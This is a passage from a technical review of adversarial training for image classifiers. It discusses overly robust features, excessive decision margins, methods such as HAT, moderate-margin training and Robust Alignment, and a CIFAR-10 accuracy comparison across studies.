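The argument assumes that people's labels define the true class, and its definition of alignment is very demanding. The argument rules out a budget that protects against every harmless change, but not a budget small enough to avoid changing the class of typical images. The usual budgets for photographs seem to be this small. Tramèr and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 19 to replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The ResNet-50 that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues examined had a training budget of 3. On CIFAR-10, earlier studies changed what people saw with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 25/255 and 32/255, three to four times the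 usual budget.

### Robust features that people do not use

The robust MNIST networks were excessively invariant, but they still scored 99% on unmodified digits, like the ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly robust features". These features predict the class within a dataset and withstand large perturbations, but they do not determine the class in general. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8.

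In their theoretical example, one coordinate is +0.5 or −0.5 and determines the true class. A second coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class in nearly all of the dataset, but hardly at all among inputs in general. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first coordinate but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is therefore accurate and robust on the dataset, but its prediction stays the same when an attack changes the true class.

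This is close to the mechanism that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proposed, because the attack hides a useful feature and leaves a more robust one in its place. It also shows why the harm can fail to show up in standard accuracy. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the two features disagree on few test images.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to break the link between overly robust features and labels by rotating and shifting the training digits before perturbing them. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often, but with large perturbation budgets, the networks still did worse than an ordinary network.

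### Margins larger than robustness requires

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training does lower standard accuracy, even at perturbation budgets that rarely change an image's class. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (2022), Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined how adversarial training changes a deep network's boundary. They attributed the accuracy loss to an unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions (directions in which an attack moves the images). Moosavi-Dezfooli had also worked on the 2020 paper that proposed this mechanism.

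A margin is excessive if it takes up space that belongs to another class. Suppose that, along some line, a cat lies at 0 and two dogs lie at 14 and 30, in units of 1/255. A boundary at 9 protects the cat against a perturbation budget of 8 and leaves both dogs on the correct side. Moving the boundary to 20 makes the cat's margin larger than the budget requires and misclassifies the dog at 14.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled images to the training data. According to *HALO* (2025), which summarises the method, a perturbation $\delta$ of an image $x$ gives a helper example $\tilde{x}$ with label $\tilde{y}$:

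$$\tilde{x} = x + 2\delta, \qquad \tilde{y} = F_{\text{std}}(x + \delta).$$

Here $F_{\text{std}}$ is the label an ordinary network predicts. If a perturbation of 8/255 makes the ordinary network classify a cat as a dog, HAT also trains on the cat with a perturbation of 16/255, labelled "dog". The rest of the loss is that of TRADES, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it, and favours the label "cat" up to 8/255. Together, the two parts pull the boundary to between 8/255 and 16/255. In effect, HAT makes the network respond again to features the ordinary network used, but only when the perturbation exceeds the budget.

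*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) attributes excessive margins to giving every image the same budget. Its method sets each image's budget using a network adversarially trained at 8/255. Images that this network misclassifies stay unperturbed. The others get a budget of 5/255, 10/255 or 15/255, depending on their highest logit, which tends to rise with the margin and is quicker to compute.

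The method also adds a penalty on the highest-scoring wrong class to the loss on perturbed images. Another term keeps the logits on unperturbed images close to those of a teacher network adversarially trained with a smaller perturbation budget, 6/255.

The 2026 Robust Alignment method of Wang and colleagues weakens the perturbations of images near the boundary, which their experiments had shown to matter little for robustness. It also asks the network's internal representation $h$ to change in proportion to a perturbation $\delta$:

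$$h(x + \mu\delta) - h(x) = \mu\big(h(x + \delta) - h(x)\big), \qquad 0 \le \mu \le 1.$$

A network that meets this condition can respond to a perturbation internally while its answer stays the same. Robustness requires only a constant answer, so the method discourages invariance beyond that. In practice, the method augments each image in two ways (by random cropping, for example), perturbs both versions and mixes them. The network's prediction for the mixture should match the mixture of its predictions for the two unperturbed versions.

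The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, all with ResNet-18 networks. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Training settings differ between the studies, so only figures from the same study are directly comparable.

| Study | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdi and colleagues | Adversarial training | 84.16% | 45.83% |
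| | TRADES | 82.85% | 48.84% |
| | HAT | 84.35% | 47.41% |
| Liang and colleagues | Adversarial training | 83.50% | 47.67% |
| | TRADES | 81.57% | 48.33% |
| | HAT | 85.95% | 47.28% |
| | Moderate-margin training | 85.32% | 48.49% |
| Wang and colleagues | Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| | TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| | Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves accuracy without reducing robustness, but the later comparisons only partly confirm this. HAT's standard accuracy was 0.2 points higher than adversarial training's in one study and 2.5 points higher in the other. Compared with TRADES, its closest relative, HAT gained 1.5 or 4.4 points of standard accuracy and lost between 1 and 1.5 points of robust accuracy. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists a better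 result for HAT on the same architecture, with 84.90% standard accuracy and 49.08% robust accuracy.

Moderate-margin training and Robust Alignment improved both standard and robust accuracy over adversarial training, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. On a larger network, however, Robust Alignment raised standard accuracy only from 87.49% to 87.54%. Wang and colleagues also compare Robust Alignment with published HAT results on CIFAR-100. HAT had higher standard accuracy (59.19% vs. 58.53%) but lower robust accuracy (23.75% vs. 25.65%).

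All these gains are small compared with the total loss of accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 94.52% accuracy in the study by Mahdi and colleagues, about ten points more than any of the adversarially trained networks in their part of the table.

### A milder objective or smaller margins

Any change that weakens adversarial training should raise standard accuracy, whether or not excessive margins had lowered it. This probably explains some of HAT's advantage over TRADES. Both methods multiply the penalty for changed predictions by an adjustable weight, which Mahdi and colleagues set to 5 for TRADES but only 2.5 for HAT on CIFAR-10. One would have to compare HAT with TRADES at equal robust accuracy to isolate the effect of the helper examples.

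Moderate-margin training shows a similar trade-off. Liang and colleagues raised the logit threshold from 2 to 4, which gave more images the smallest budget. Standard accuracy rose from 85.32% to 87.71%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 55.58% to 52.13%.

Overall, though, the method mainly redistributes the perturbations rather than weakening them. In its original design, 40% of the correctly classified images receive the smallest budget and 30% receive each of the two larger ones. If the logit thresholds divide the images similarly, the average budget for these images is 9.5/255. The average over all images is about 7.9/255 if a sixth of them are misclassified and stay unperturbed. But the method's gains may also come from the teacher or the new loss, so they are weak evidence about margins.

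Liang and colleagues found that their method left fewer images very close to the boundary than adversarial training did, and more images far from it, so their measurements do not show generally smaller margins either. Margins could still have shrunk in the directions where Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call them excessive, because Liang and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction.

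Methods that don't aim to reduce margins can also improve both accuracies. Mahdi and colleagues added a penalty to TRADES that discourages changed predictions on the previous epoch's adversarial examples as well as the current ones. The penalty encourages more consistency, yet it raised standard accuracy from 82.85% to 83.08% and robust accuracy from 48.84% to 49.79%. Adding the same penalty to HAT raised its standard accuracy to 85.51% and its robust accuracy to 49.24%.

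The filtering experiments give a better idea of how much the hidden features contribute to accuracy. Training DenseNet-121 on low-pass CIFAR-10 images lowered its accuracy on the original images by 3.4 points, whereas adversarial training lowered it by 10.1 points. In the ResNet-18 comparison by Huang and colleagues, the corresponding losses were 2.4 and 12.5 points. So ignoring high frequencies probably accounts for only a fifth to a third of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. The same mechanism could explain the rest if adversarial training also hides fragile features at low frequencies, but there could be other causes.

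### Complicated boundaries and too little data

Many researchers think adversarial training lowers accuracy by making the boundary too complicated, a view that *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes as widely recognised. Adversarial training requires the same consistency around every training image, including those close to another class. The boundary must then bend around many small regions, where its exact shape is of little use for classifying new images. Wang and colleagues hold a version of this view, and Liang and colleagues also think adversarially trained networks need complicated boundaries to memorise their adversarial examples.

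Paiton and colleagues measured flatter boundaries after adversarial training, which is evidence against the view that boundary complexity explains the loss of accuracy. It does not refute that view, because a boundary can be flat at the measured points and still divide the input space into many pieces. But researchers who hold the view would need to measure complexity another way, such as by counting how often the classifier's answer changes along paths between images.

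Wu and Yu described a trade-off between minimum and average margins that could explain the lost accuracy without assuming complicated boundaries or lost features. Training that enlarges the average margin can leave the hardest images on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

Another explanation is that robust classification needs more data. Wang and colleagues study a model introduced by Schmidt and colleagues, in which each class is a cloud of points around its centre. They prove that the gap between the lower bounds on robust and standard error grows with the number of dimensions $d$, and that on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled samples can close it.

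A calculation for a similar setting shows why. Suppose inputs have $d = 10{,}000$ coordinates and noise with a standard deviation of 10. Each coordinate of a class centre is +1 or −1, with opposite signs for the two classes. The weights of a linear classifier are the average of the training samples, each multiplied by its label. With one sample, standard accuracy is about 84%, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.5 reduces accuracy to about 0.1%, because the attack exploits the noise in all 10,000 weights. With $\sqrt{d} = 100$ samples, the noise in the weights is ten times smaller, so standard accuracy is almost 100% and robust accuracy is about 99.8%.

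Results on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. The robust network that Wu and colleagues trained with generated images in 2025 had a standard accuracy about a point higher than the ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard, although the architectures differ. A classifier therefore does not have to lose ten points of standard accuracy to be robust at a budget of 8/255.

The need for more data is compatible with the proposed mechanism, because hiding fragile features may lower accuracy only until the network has enough images to learn robust features that can replace them. If so, a network trained with generated images should still have very large margins at high frequencies. If those margins instead shrank as standard accuracy rose, the network would have started to use the high-frequency features again. It could do this without losing robust accuracy by using them for the test images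 that it classifies correctly only when they are unperturbed.
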